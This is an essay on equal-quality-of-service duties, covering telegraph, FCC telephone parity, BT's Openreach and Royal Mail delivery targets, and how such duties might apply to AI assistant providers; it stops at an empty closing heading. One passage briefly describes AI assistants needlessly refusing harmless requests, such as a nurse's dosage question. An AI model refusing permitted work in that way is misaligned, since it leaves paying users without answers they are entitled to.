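# Equal Quality of Service Duties for AI Assistants

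## What a duty of equal quality is

An equal quality duty legally requires a company to give comparable quality of service to all the customers the duty covers, in addition to any duty to serve them at all. Lawmakers and regulators have imposed such duties on telegraph, telephone, postal and electricity companies, often because customers had no other provider. Some policy researchers now want a similar duty for the companies behind general-purpose conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which hundreds of millions of people use.

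A duty of equal quality governs how well a company serves customers once it has accepted them and charged them a lawful price. It is easy to confuse with two other duties. A duty to serve forbids a company from turning away customers who are willing to pay, and a duty to charge fair prices forbids it from charging too much.

Lawyers tend to count four obligations of public utilities. The textbook *The Regulation of Public Utilities* lists them as serving everyone who applies, providing safe and adequate service, treating all customers on equal terms and charging a "just and reasonable" price. Barbara Cherry (JURIST, 2019) gives nearly the same list for telecommunications carriers, and explains the ban on unreasonable discrimination as a duty to treat similarly situated customers similarly. Customers are similarly situated when they are alike in the respects that may lawfully affect service,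 such as the product they bought or the cost of serving them.

Two items on that list concern quality. "Adequate" means that the service is good enough, and "equal terms" means that it is as good as other customers get. If a telephone company's lines crackle for everybody, its service is equal but inadequate. If all its lines are clear but it repairs faults within hours in one district and within days in another, its service may well be adequate but unequal.

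A duty of equal quality addresses unequal treatment that rules on access and price still allow. Suppose a telegraph company must accept every message and may charge no more than three dollars. Two grain merchants each hand in a message and pay. The clerk sends one at once and holds the other until evening, after the market has closed. The company has obeyed both rules, but the second merchant paid for a service that was nearly worthless.

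Judges first made a version of this argument about prices. In *Messenger v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1874), the court reasoned that a carrier with a duty to accommodate everyone could still exclude some people "by the indirect means of unequal prices". Slow or careless service can exclude them just as effectively.

The U.S. Supreme Court explicitly connected price and quality in *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Central Office Telephone, Inc* (1998). "Rates, however, do not exist in isolation," Justice Scalia wrote. A price means something only when one knows what service comes with it, so better service at the same price can be discrimination, just as a lower price for the same service can. The case is an awkward precedent for dissatisfied customers, though. A reseller of long-distance calls had complained that AT&T filled its orders late. The Court held that faster, guaranteed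 service outside AT&T's published terms would have been an unlawful privilege, and the reseller lost the $1.154 million judgment it had won. A complaint about unequal treatment belonged under a different section of the Communications Act.

A duty of equal quality does not require identical service. In *Western Union v. Call Publishing* (1901), one newspaper in Lincoln, Nebraska, had paid $5 per hundred words for its telegraphed news while a rival paid $1.50. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict for the paper that paid more. It said that everyone has equal rights "both in respect to service and charges", but that there was "no cast iron line of uniformity". A company may charge different prices for different kinds of service if the difference in price is reasonably related to the difference in service. Most arguments about an equal quality duty are about what counts as a reasonable relation.

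### From common carriers to the telegraph

A common carrier is a business that must carry for anyone who asks. The idea comes from medieval England. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gives the example of a farmer who needs to get his crop across the river to market and a ferryman who favours the local lord's produce on the lord's instructions. The common law responded with a "duty to deal", which barred essential services from discriminating among those who wanted to use them.

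The duties matured at different times. In *The Special Law Governing Public Service Corporations*, the Harvard law professor Wyman (1911) says the law had known the duty to serve all at a reasonable rate "from olden times". He writes that twenty-five years earlier, the duty to provide adequate facilities had barely advanced beyond the ordinary law of negligence, and most authorities denied any duty not to discriminate. Some courts of the period held that every shipper could demand a reasonable price, but not the same price as his neighbour. By 1911, Wyman called the ban on discrimination the most important duty of all.

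Telegraph companies had a rule about equal treatment much earlier. Samuel Morse and his partners set up the Magnetic Telegraph Company to run a line between New York and Washington. Its articles, which the founders signed in Washington on 15 May 1845, opened the line to everyone who paid the regular charges and promised to take customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station" (Magnetic Telegraph Company, *Articles of Association, and Charter from the State of Maryland*, 1847). *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), evidence to a US Senate subcommittee from a technology policy director at Vanderbilt University, describes the rule as an 1846 bylaw under a Maryland charter. However, the charter, the Maryland General Assembly's *An act to incorporate the Magnetic Telegraph Company*, dates from February 1847 and does not contain the rule.

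The charter gave priority to the state. The company had to send official messages immediately in war, riot or the pursuit of criminals, at no more than the ordinary price, and staff who refused risked fines and prison. The company's own articles, not the charter, protected the ordinary customer's place in the queue, with their own exceptions for public emergencies and the prevention of crime.

To carry out this promise, the company's office rules barred anyone from holding the telegraph for more than fifteen minutes while another person waited. But that limit applied only among people at the same station, and no station could interrupt another while it was sending, so a customer in Wilmington might have to wait through a long run of messages from Washington. Another rule promised a refund if the telegraph's fault or delay entirely defeated a message's purpose, though clerks were to insist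 on proof "beyond a doubt".

Ramzanali attributes the rule that telegraph messages be sent in order to the practice of the Post Office and to a wish to curb speculators who profited from getting news before everyone else. Legislatures adopted the principle quickly, starting with New York in 1848. Outside the United States, the New South Wales Parliament required in 1857 that telegraph offices send and deliver messages in the order they received them.

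In June 1860 the U.S. Congress combined all three duties in *An Act to facilitate Communication between the Atlantic and Pacific States*, which offered up to $40,000 a year for ten years, plus the use of public land, to whoever would build a telegraph line from Missouri to San Francisco. In return, the operators had to open the line to all citizens, charge no more than three dollars for a ten-word message, and transmit messages "impartially" in the order they were received, with government dispatches first. That last duty covered messages from connecting telegraph lines as well as individuals, so it protected other companies that depended on the network.

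First come, first served is a limited kind of equality. It sets the order in which people are served but not how quickly, so a company with too few wires can follow the rule fully even if everyone waits all day.

Scholars disagree about how much this history can prove. Ramzanali presents a continuous tradition that followed each new technology, as when Connecticut legislators added "or telephone" to their telegraph law in 1879. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, an article about attempts to regulate social media as common carriage, argues that there is no single coherent law of common carriage. He separates the question of which companies are common carriers from the question of which rules they must follow, and shows that American legislators answered both industry by industry, covering railroads in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and interstate telegraph and telephone companies in 1910.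 They later released airlines and trucking from much of this regulation. If Reid is right, calling an AI company a common carrier would settle little about which rules it must follow, and someone would still have to write those rules and defend them on their merits.

### Universal service

Universal service is the policy that everyone, including people who are costly to reach, can get a basic service at an affordable price. It often accompanies common carriage, but Noam (1997), in *Will Universal Service and Common Carriage Survive the Telecommunications Act of 1996?*, calls the two "related but distinct". Common carriage aims at equal treatment among users, while universal service involves extending a network across society and geography and funding that extension. In American telephony, a monopoly traditionally provided the funding by using profits from some customers to keep prices down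 for others, especially homes and rural areas.

Offering everyone the same terms, giving everyone access, and serving everyone equally well are different duties. If a telephone company offers to connect anyone who pays the true cost of the line, it treats a farmer forty miles from the nearest exchange the same as everyone else, but he still has no telephone if he can't afford the line. A subsidy can get him one, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will come promptly when the line fails.

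Noam expected universal service to survive competition because voters who benefit from subsidies can form a majority. He expected common carriage to decline because carriers bound by it would lose out to rivals free to choose their customers and make private deals with them. AI providers compete hard, so a duty of equal treatment may be harder to sustain for AI assistants than it was for a telephone monopoly.

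### Three yardsticks

An order to provide "comparable" quality means little until someone decides what to compare. Regulators have used three kinds of standard. A parity rule, which telephone regulators relied on heavily, requires a company to give others the same service it gives itself or its own customers. An area standard sets the same target for every region, as postal regulators have done. A guaranteed minimum, used in electricity regulation, sets the lowest quality each customer is owed, and often requires a payment when the company fails to provide it.

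The choice can change whether the same facts breach the duty. For example, a hypothetical telephone company might repair faults in an average of two days in the city and six in the hills, with the same averages for customers of a rival that rents its lines.

- Under a parity rule it has done nothing wrong.
- Under an area standard of three days it fails in the hills.
- Under a guaranteed minimum of eight days the averages are beside the point. A household that waited eleven days gets its payment, even if every neighbour had a working line by the next morning.

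If the company slows every repair to ten days, it still satisfies the parity rule, since it treats its own customers just as badly, but it breaks the other two. If it instead repairs its own customers' lines in one day and the rival's in three, everywhere, it breaks only the parity rule.

A guaranteed minimum is the least egalitarian of these devices, because it doesn't limit differences above that minimum. It still belongs here because the minimum is the same for everyone, and a customer can check it without knowing how the company treated anybody else. The telegraph company's refund was an early and rather grudging example.

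### What an AI assistant is

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has been trained on enormous amounts of text and composes replies to what people write. Users seldom deal with the model directly. They reach it through what Lawrence, policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, calls an "application layer" in his essay *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* A person types a question into an app, and the app adds standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. It sends all this to the model, which runs on computers in a data centre, and displays the reply.

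A model provider is a company that runs a large model and sells access to it. It may sell access through its own app or through an API, the programming interface that lets other companies' software use the model. A bank's help window and a programmer's coding tool may both use the same model. The provider's customers are the people who use its app and the businesses that buy API access. Those businesses serve many more users, who have no contract with the provider. Ramzanali's proposal for a nondiscrimination rule on price, speed and service quality mainly concerns the businesses that buy through the API.

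What would such a duty compare? Some parts of an assistant's quality are matters the provider controls and can record:

- availability, meaning whether the assistant responds at all, which depends on outages and on usage limits;
- speed, both the wait before a reply starts and the time it takes to finish;
- features, such as voice, web search or the ability to read a file;
- model version, since one product name can cover several models of different ability, and a user may not know which of them answered.

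Accuracy is harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether the answer was right. Needless refusals, where the assistant declines a harmless request, are also harder to measure. For example, a nurse might ask for the maximum safe dose of a common drug and be advised to consult a professional. This closely resembles a breach of the duty to serve, but limited to a single question, because the nurse has an account and has paid her subscription but doesn't get an answer.

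These parts also trade off against each other. A smaller model may reply faster but make more mistakes, and a more cautious one may give fewer dangerous answers but refuse more innocent questions. The Supreme Court's point about prices therefore applies to the parts of quality too. A rule that covered only speed would let a provider reply equally quickly to every customer while giving some of them a weaker model.

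A more fundamental difference from a telephone line is that a model produces the content itself, whereas telephone networks are, as Lawrence puts it, "merely passive pipes". A line carries a muddled sentence as faithfully as a clear one, but the quality of an assistant's answer depends partly on how the user asks the question. Suppose two people use the same model at the same price. One writes that his chest hurts and asks why, while the other also gives her age, when the pain began and what medicines she takes. She will probably get the more useful answer.

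It is not obvious who is responsible for that shortfall. A supporter of an equal quality duty can say that an assistant's main job is to cope with the way ordinary people write, and that a good one would have asked the man a follow-up question. An opponent can reply that telephone companies were never held responsible for what their customers said on the phone. The dispute also affects how to test for equal quality, which a later section covers. Sending identical questions from different accounts would show whether the provider treats those accounts alike, but it would miss any loss in quality caused by people's own wording. Comparing real conversations would capture that loss, but mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between the people asking.

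## Telephone rules: service equal to what the company gives itself

For most of the twentieth century, American telephone law compared one customer's service with another's. Section 202(a) of the Communications Act of 1934, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by a common carrier in its charges, practices, facilities or services. The ban covers only "like" services, so a customer with an ordinary line can't demand what someone else gets with a different product. The section also bans undue preferences for any person, class of persons or locality, so it protects whole towns as well as individual customers. A carrier that knowingly breaks the rule forfeits $6,000 per offence and $300 for each day the offence continues, amounts Congress set in 1989.

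Courts and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, judge these complaints using a three-part test described in the Benton Institute's *The paid prioritization ban in historical context*. The customer must show that the service was like the one another customer received, and that the company treated the two of them differently. The company must then justify the difference. Suppose a shop waits nine days for a line while the bank across the street waits two. If both ordered the same kind of line, the company must justify the shop's longer wait. It would probably succeed if the bank's building already had spare wiring, and fail if it served the bank sooner because of a friendship with the manager.

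This test suited a monopoly, where everyone who bought service was a customer and the obvious comparison was with other customers. It doesn't measure how well the company serves itself, which became important once telephone companies had rivals.

### Rivals that depend on the monopoly

Until 1996 local telephone companies were officially approved monopolies. The Telecommunications Act of that year opened their markets. A newcomer could build its own network and connect it to the existing company's, rent parts of that company's network, or buy its services wholesale and resell them. All three required help from the existing company, known as the incumbent. The FCC's *Performance Measurements and Reporting Requirements for Operations Support Systems* (1998), a proposal for tracking how incumbents treated newcomers, described the incumbent as "both the retailer's sole supplier and its biggest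 competitor". Because newcomers had no other supplier, the incumbent didn't risk losing them by providing poor service, as a wholesaler in a competitive market would. A household that gave up on a newcomer was also likely to go back to the incumbent.

Congress therefore changed the standard to parity. Section 251(c)(2)(C), part of the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* section, requires an incumbent to connect its network to a rival's at a quality "at least equal" to what it provides to itself, its subsidiaries and affiliates, or any other company it connects with. Without a decent connection, a newcomer's customers might struggle to call anyone outside its network, and few people would want its service.

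The duty binds only incumbents, defined mainly as the companies already providing local service in an area when the Act became law. Rural telephone companies are exempt until a rival makes a genuine request and the state regulator finds that meeting it would be feasible and not unduly expensive. A company with fewer than 2 percent of the nation's lines can also ask its state regulator to suspend or modify the duty.

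The FCC explained how it read the duty in an order published in the Federal Register (1996) that August. Section 251 also requires "nondiscriminatory" terms. Because Congress had left out the words "unjust or unreasonable", which qualify the ban on discrimination in section 202(a), the FCC concluded that Congress wanted a stricter standard. It also dropped its older reading, under which a company discriminated only if it treated one outside party worse than another. That reading would have let an incumbent treat all its rivals equally badly, which it now had good reason to do.

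The FCC required incumbents to give rivals connections "at least indistinguishable" in quality from their own. Incumbents had to design both to the same technical standards, including the one for how often calls could fail at the busiest time of day. If an incumbent built its own links so that one call in a hundred failed at peak hours, it couldn't build a rival's links so that five in a hundred did.

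Some companies wanted the FCC to count only the quality that telephone users notice. The FCC refused because an incumbent could then handicap rivals in ways callers wouldn't notice, such as in how it handled their orders. The resulting *Interconnection* rule also covers quality as the rival company perceives it. It applies to timing too, so an incumbent that connects its own affiliate in a week can't make a rival wait a month.

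The FCC also had to address claims that equal service was impossible. The Act requires connection wherever it is "technically feasible", and the FCC's order in the Federal Register required the incumbent to prove otherwise, because the incumbent had the relevant information. An earlier successful connection of the same quality at a similar point was strong evidence that another was feasible. The incumbent could not refuse because of expense, since the rival had to pay the cost plus a reasonable profit. To refuse because of a threat to the network's reliability, the incumbent needed clear and convincing evidence of specific and significant harm.

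### Orders, installations and repairs

A good connection to the incumbent's network is of little use to a new phone company that can't sign up customers. Suppose a household calls a new company that rents its lines from the incumbent. While the customer is on the phone, the clerk needs to check the address, find a free number and offer an installation date, using information in the incumbent's databases. The clerk then sends the incumbent an order and waits for confirmation. One of the incumbent's technicians connects the line. If the line later goes dead, the household complains to the new company, which has to pass the complaint to the incumbent. The new company also needs the incumbent's records to bill the household.

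The incumbent's own clerks could usually see the databases on a screen and place an order during the call. A rival that had to send in a form and wait for an answer would look incompetent by comparison, even if the line it eventually provided was perfect. The FCC therefore treated the computer systems, databases and staff behind these tasks as part of what the incumbent had to share. It relied on the Act's requirements for nondiscriminatory treatment in renting network parts and reselling services, not on the "at least equal" clause about connections.

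Incumbents that used electronic systems for their own ordering, installation, repair or billing had until 1 January 1997 to offer rivals "at least equivalent" electronic access. A coalition of local telephone companies and the long-distance carrier Sprint asked for a delay until the industry had agreed national technical standards. The FCC refused in *Implementation of the Local Competition Provisions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1996), saying that a delay would needlessly hold up competition. However, it didn't expect to punish companies making an honest effort on a timetable their state regulator had approved.

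After the deadline, rivals complained about the access they were getting, and by late 1997 state regulators were asking for help in judging whether incumbents were complying. In April 1998 the FCC proposed a common set of measurements covering the whole life of a customer's order, such as how long installation took, how often new lines developed trouble and how quickly they were repaired. The set also included the accuracy of the database that emergency operators use to find a caller's address. Channel Futures' *FCC Proposes 12 ILEC Measurements* describes a shorter FCC list, which included the share of rivals' orders that incumbents completed on time and the share of orders with due dates for which incumbents gave advance warning of a problem.

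The 1998 proposal offered the states a non-binding model and set no targets for any of these measures. The lack of targets is consistent with a parity rule, under which the incumbent's own record is the target and the regulator doesn't have to decide how fast a repair should be. The regulator does have to decide how large a gap between two averages must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and that problem became a statistical speciality.

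The parity rule didn't produce the lasting competition that Congress wanted. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won" in the thirty years after the Act, and that mergers have in key respects reassembled the old AT&T monopoly. This is weak evidence about service quality, because rivals can receive equal treatment and still lose to a larger company. In October 2020 the FCC (2020) circulated a draft order that would end many of the duties to rent out network parts, including most access to the support systems. The equal quality rule for connections has lasted better. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Interconnection requirements* apply a version of it to every local telephone utility in the state, not only incumbents.

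### The fight over superior quality

The words "at least equal" led to a long dispute. The FCC reasoned in the Federal Register that equality was only a minimum. If a rival asked for a better connection than the incumbent used for itself, the incumbent had to provide it where technically feasible, and the rival had to pay for it. The FCC argued that rivals could then compete by offering new services that the incumbent's ordinary connections couldn't support. A similar rule covered rented parts of the network.

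The incumbents sued, and in 1997 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck both rules down. It agreed that "at least equal" sets a minimum, but held that the FCC couldn't make incumbents exceed it, though they could agree to. The court added that rivals had a right to rent parts of the incumbent's existing network, not of a superior one not yet built. It also said that having rivals pay couldn't create a duty that Congress hadn't imposed.

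The FCC didn't appeal this part of the ruling. In 1999, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed other parts of the case and confirmed that the commission had wide authority to make rules under the Act. When the case returned to the Eighth Circuit, the FCC argued that this authority justified the superior quality rules. Judge Hansen (2000), in *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC*, rejected the argument. He wrote that the phrase "at least equal in quality" set a minimum and did "not require anything more", and that the FCC could not change Congress's words. He also called it "self-evident" that an incumbent may not give a rival a worse connection than it gives itself. After another Supreme Court decision, the Eighth Circuit's *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002) withdrew the parts of Hansen's ruling on pricing and on combining network parts, but left his ruling on superior quality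 in place.

The court had the better reading of the words, because a duty to provide "at least" a certain quality doesn't require anything higher. But the FCC's economic point is still an argument about what the law should be. A newcomer that relies on the incumbent's network can't offer anything better than the incumbent has chosen to build. The incumbents could answer that a duty to build whatever a competitor orders would let rivals direct their engineers' work, no matter who paid for it.

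In 1997 the court accepted that incumbents might have to modify their facilities so that rivals could connect, even under a rule of equal treatment. But they didn't have to build rivals a better network than the one they already had.

### Openreach and equivalence of inputs

Britain took a stricter approach. BT, the former state monopoly, owned nearly all the lines into British homes and also sold telephone and broadband service over them in competition with companies that rented the same lines. In 2005, to avoid a full competition inquiry that might have led to its breakup, BT gave legally binding undertakings to Ofcom, the communications regulator. It moved the lines and the engineers who maintained them into a separate division called Openreach, which opened in January 2006.

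The central undertaking was "equivalence of inputs". For the products it covered, BT had to supply its own retail business and its rivals with the same product, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same systems and processes. If a rival's clerk had to book an engineer through a slow and unreliable ordering system, BT's clerk had to use it too.

The American rule allows an incumbent to keep its own systems and give rivals something equivalent, so someone has to compare the results and argue about the differences. Under equivalence of inputs, much of that comparison is unnecessary, because an engineer who sabotaged the shared ordering system would sabotage BT too. BT also gained a commercial reason to fix faults in the system. But it had to do a lot of rebuilding to move its own retail operations off systems it had designed for a single integrated company.

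Ofcom concluded that this wasn't enough. Its 2016 review found that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interest, particularly about where and how to invest, because BT controlled its budget and strategy. Identical ordering systems can't prevent that, because if BT's retail arm wants one kind of network upgrade and its rivals want another, Openreach can choose BT's and then offer it to everyone on the same terms. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though still within the BT group.

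### The promise to rural households

Parity rules protect companies that buy from the incumbent, and households benefit only indirectly. Separately, section 254(b)(3) of the 1996 Act sets out the principle that people in all regions, including rural and high-cost areas, should have access to services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities, at reasonably comparable prices. The FCC and the states must base their universal service policies on this principle, but it doesn't give a rural customer with poor service a claim against the telephone company.

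A federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, rejected the FCC's first definition of "reasonably comparable" in 2001 as too vague. The commission then adopted a numerical test for areas served by the larger telephone companies. Under the FCC's *Rate comparability review and certification for areas served by non-rural carriers* (2005), each state had to certify every year whether its rural prices were reasonably comparable to urban prices nationwide. A state could presume that they were if they stayed below two standard deviations above the average urban price. If urban prices follow a bell curve, only about one in forty is higher than that, so a rural price could pass even if it exceeded nearly all urban prices.

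In 2005 the Tenth Circuit rejected this test too, objecting that the FCC had in effect accepted the existing gap between rural and urban prices, although Congress had told it to advance universal service as well as preserve it. The FCC's *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service*, a notice from January 2006, asked the public how to define the phrase. The commission later left its support system for these areas largely unchanged, and another appeals court upheld that decision in 2011.

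Nearly all of this effort went into prices. The annual certificates didn't cover how long rural customers waited for repairs. When critics raised the issue of whether services were comparable, the FCC argued in its court brief that the services eligible for support were already reasonably comparable in cities and the countryside. A promise that covers both price and quality can easily turn into a promise about price, because price is a single number and quality has many parts.

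### A parity rule for AI assistants

The closest match to the 1996 arrangement is a model provider that competes with its own API customers. For example, a small company might sell a coding tool built on a large provider's model while the provider sells its own coding tool. The provider could give its own tool the newest model a month early, shorter waits or higher usage limits. A parity rule would require the provider to offer the small company the same model on the same day, with the same speed and limits. If the rule, like the FCC's, applied to more than what users notice, it would also cover technical support and advance notice of changes to the model. The U.S. Code already requires incumbent telephone companies to give public notice of changes that affect how other companies use their networks.

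Brookings proposes similar rules, which would make models and computing power available on nondiscriminatory terms, subject to safety and national security. But it also reports that models are starting to become interchangeable commodities and that competition is squeezing profits. This suggests an objection to the rules, because the FCC justified parity in telephony partly on the ground that rivals had no other supplier. A coding company that can quickly switch to another model has a remedy that a new telephone company lacked in 1998. Supporters can reply that switching is often harder than it looks, because a product tuned to one model may work badly with another.

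A regulator would also have to decide which parts of its service the provider must supply to rivals. The FCC drew up a minimum list of six kinds of points at which rivals could connect to a telephone network. For an AI assistant, the list might include only the model, or also the web search, the memory of past conversations and the standing instructions that make the provider's own app work well. A short list lets the provider keep much of the quality for itself, while a long one gives rivals a finished product to offer under their own names and leaves the provider with less reason to improve it.

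Equivalence of inputs would be simpler to check. The provider's own app would have to use the same public API as everyone else's, at the same price and with the same queue priority. But some features work well because the same engineers design both the model and the app, and strict separation might make those features worse or delay them.

None of these versions would help a user who gets poorer answers than her neighbour from the same app. A parity rule measures service against how the provider treats its own users. If the model handles her dialect badly, it will handle it equally badly through a rival's app.

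### When the company serves itself badly

An incumbent that is equally slow to repair everyone's lines still satisfies a parity rule. Ordinarily a company would hesitate to neglect its own customers, because they would leave. But when its rivals rent the same lines from it, a customer who switches will wait for the same technicians, so the company can save money on repairs and lose little business.

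An incumbent can also neglect the particular services its rivals need. Suppose rivals depend heavily on a type of rented line that the incumbent's own retail business hardly uses. Slow repairs to those lines would barely affect that business, even if the incumbent applied the same slow schedule to its own few. The FCC partly addressed this by reading "just" and "reasonable" in the Act as requiring terms that give an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete". A company might fail to offer such terms even while treating itself the same way. However, that standard is vaguer than parity, and it protects competitors from being shut out more than it protects customers from poor service.

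Equivalence of inputs guaranteed that BT and its rivals waited in the same queue for an Openreach engineer, but it didn't limit how long they waited. So in 2014 Ofcom added minimum standards for how quickly Openreach had to install lines and repair faults.

An AI provider could comply with a parity rule in the same way. When demand is high, it might switch both its own app and every company that uses its API to a smaller, cheaper model. Everyone would get worse answers at the busiest time of day but would have no grounds for complaint under the rule.

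## Postal rules: the same standard in every area

British postal regulation sets a fixed level of quality, unlike a parity rule. A set share of letters must arrive within a set number of days, both nationally and in each part of the country. Royal Mail, the national postal company, must also charge the same for a stamp wherever the letter is going, so people sending letters that are cheap to deliver locally help pay for deliveries to distant villages. Without a quality rule, Royal Mail could recover some of that money by delivering to the villages late.

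### Royal Mail's national and local targets

A First Class letter should arrive the next working day and a Second Class letter within three working days. For about twenty years, until March 2026, Royal Mail had to deliver 93 percent of First Class mail and 98.5 percent of Second Class mail on time. Both targets applied to the national average over a year, excluding the Christmas period.

First Class mail also had a target for each postcode area. As Ofcom worded it in a 2016 decision, at least 91.5 percent of stamped or metered items had to arrive the next working day. Three of the United Kingdom's 121 postcode areas are exempt because they are so remote: the Hebrides, Shetland, and the area covering Orkney and part of the Scottish mainland.

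The national target isn't enough because Royal Mail could meet it while delivering much of the mail to remote places late. If nine letters in ten go to towns and 96 percent of those arrive on time, the national average reaches the 93 percent target even when only 66 percent of letters to remote places are on time. People in those places would get a third of their First Class mail late. Ofcom's *Review of the universal postal service and other postal regulation*, a set of proposals from January 2025, gives this reason for the local target and notes that most other countries have nothing like it.

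Royal Mail measures its performance with test letters. Ofcom's *Decision finding Royal Mail contravened its Quality of Service performance targets* (2024), which covers the year to March 2024, describes the method. A market research agency recruits households and businesses across the country to post items to each other and record when they send and receive them. Royal Mail doesn't know who the participants are and can't tell their letters from others, so it can't give them special care. An auditor appointed by Ofcom checks the national results.

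Because the test letters are only a sample, each result has a margin of error, and Ofcom takes no action against Royal Mail if the top of that margin reaches the target. For a single postcode area the margin has been one or two percentage points either way, so an area with a measured result of 90 percent could pass a 91.5 percent target. Ofcom can also allow for exceptional events, such as extreme weather.

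### Results and fines

Between 2012 and early 2020, Royal Mail usually met its national First Class target or came within about 1.5 percentage points of it. The local target was harder to meet, and in 2018/19 Royal Mail met it in only 75 of 118 areas. After allowing for disruption from motorway works, Ofcom still found ten areas below the target. Ofcom fined Royal Mail £1.5 million, but only for missing the national target.

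Performance collapsed in the pandemic and did not recover. The table gives the results Royal Mail reported, before any allowances.

| Year to March | First Class on time (target 93%) | Second Class on time (target 98.5%) | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 73.7% | 90.7% | £5.6 million, November 2023 |
| 2024 | 74.5% | 92.4% | £10.5 million, December 2024 |
| 2025 | 76.5% | 92.2% | £21 million, October 2025 |
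| 2026 | 75.7% | 90.2% | Investigation opened June 2026 |

Strikes explain part of the first year's failure. But even after Ofcom (2024) adjusted for the strikes, a heatwave and a runway closure at Stansted airport, First Class mail was 11 points short of its target. For the following year, Ofcom considered a penalty of £30–40 million but settled on a much smaller one, partly because Royal Mail's finances were weak and partly because the targets were under review. Ofcom's *Investigation into Royal Mail's quality of service performance in 2024/25* (2025) found that the company had again not done enough to improve. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, said that the fines had had little impact.

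All three fines were for missing national targets, although local performance was just as bad. *Post services for low income rural consumers* (Remmington, Craig and colleagues, 2025), written for the watchdog Consumer Scotland, reports that Royal Mail missed its target in all 118 areas in 2024/25. When the whole country is far below standard, a local target adds little to the case against the company.

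The local figures contradict the assumption that poor service is mainly a rural problem. Remmington and colleagues compared Scottish areas. In Dumfries, where 58 percent of postcodes are rural, 86.8 percent of First Class mail arrived on time. In Perth, which is equally rural, the figure was 63 percent, and in Glasgow, which is almost entirely urban, it was 77.2 percent. A year later, GB News' *Royal Mail failing delivery targets in every UK postcode area* put Paisley, near Glasgow, last in the country at 62.7 percent, with Oxford and the London suburbs of Croydon and Ilford also among the worst ten. Post & Parcel's *Postcomm tells Royal Mail to tighten up on poorly performing postcode areas* reported a similar pattern under an earlier 90 percent standard, when several of the failing areas were densely populated.

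Local management is a likely cause. In its decision on Royal Mail's performance in 2022/23, Ofcom worried that short-staffed delivery offices were deciding on the day which mail to deliver, and that the company had too little control over those decisions. An area standard can reveal this kind of failure in suburbs as well as in mountainous areas.

It can't show whether one kind of mail is being delayed so that another can go first. North Edinburgh News' *Ofcom is failing to drive fast enough improvements to national postal service* quotes a parliamentary committee's complaint that Ofcom had not seriously investigated whether Royal Mail holds back letters in favour of more profitable parcels. Ofcom (2026) has since included the question in its investigation of 2025/26.

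### The 2025 reform

Royal Mail delivered 20 billion letters a year two decades ago and 6.5 billion in 2025. A postal worker now passes more addresses to deliver fewer letters, so each letter costs more. In July 2025 Ofcom relaxed the rules. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2025) sets out the decisions:

- Royal Mail may deliver Second Class letters every other weekday, and no longer on Saturdays. First Class letters still go out six days a week.
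- The national targets fell to 90 percent for First Class and 95 percent for Second Class.
- The local First Class target fell from 91.5 to 87 percent.
- New backstop targets limit long delays. Royal Mail must deliver 99 percent of First Class mail within three working days and 99 percent of Second Class mail within five.

The new delivery pattern became lawful on 28 July 2025 and the new targets took effect on 1 April 2026, according to Royal Mail Wholesale's *Ofcom publishes its decision on universal service reform*.

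Ofcom's main argument for lower targets was that the last few percentage points of punctuality are by far the most expensive, because they require spare staff and vehicles for days when something goes wrong. Royal Mail estimated that raising First Class performance from 77 to 82.5 percent would cost £20–30 million. It estimated that reaching 90 percent would cost another £60–80 million a year, and the final step to 93 percent a further £120–180 million a year. Royal Mail had an interest in high estimates, but Ofcom also had survey evidence that customers minded higher prices more than slightly less punctual post.

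Royal Mail wanted Ofcom to abolish the local target, or to cut it to 86 percent and let six areas fail each year. Ofcom looked at how local results varied around the average in years when national performance was near 90 percent. It calculated that more than 99.7 percent of areas would reach 86 percent anyway, so a target at that level would give Royal Mail no reason to improve service in the weakest ones. Ofcom therefore proposed 87 percent, and rejected the six permitted failures because the same six areas could fail every year.

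Even so, the reform allows more inequality, because it doubles the permitted gap between an area and the national target from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Ofcom had found that the gap between the best and worst areas widens when national performance falls, since having fewer spare staff leaves each area more exposed to bad luck. Keeping the old limit would have forced Royal Mail to perform above 90 percent nationally, which would have undone much of the saving.

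Royal Mail has not yet met the lower targets. Under the new rules, it delivered 85 percent of First Class mail on time in the first quarter and 82.5 percent in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (2026). On-time delivery of Second Class mail fell from 91.4 to 87.2 percent, and the company postponed part of its reorganisation until after Christmas.

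Royal Mail (2026) gave a higher figure for the first of those quarters, reporting that 93 percent of all letters arrived on time. That average includes bulk mail from banks, hospitals and government departments, which makes up most of the post. Both kinds of stamped mail were below 93 percent, so the rest must have averaged above it. Some bulk products allow more days for delivery, so this doesn't prove that Royal Mail favours large customers. But an average across products can hide poor service to one group as easily as an average across regions can.

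### Who falls outside the local standard

The three exempt areas have no delivery target of their own. Remmington and colleagues found that only three or four in every ten First Class letters reached the islands the next working day in 2024/25. They accept that ferry timetables make the ordinary target unrealistic there, but argue for a lower one suited to the islands. I find this persuasive, because a limit of two or three days can still be sensible where next-day delivery is often impossible. They also asked Ofcom to monitor the new backstop in each postcode area, since 1 percent of the nation's mail could include a great many of the islands' letters.

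Second Class mail has no local targets. At meetings in autumn 2025 organised by the Communications Consumer Panel, an advisory body, participants pointed out that there weren't even local figures for it. So nobody outside Royal Mail can easily tell whether the move to alternate-weekday delivery has hurt some places more than others. Bulk mail is outside the universal service, although it includes many of the letters that most need to arrive on time, such as those about hospital appointments.

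### Rural mail in the United States

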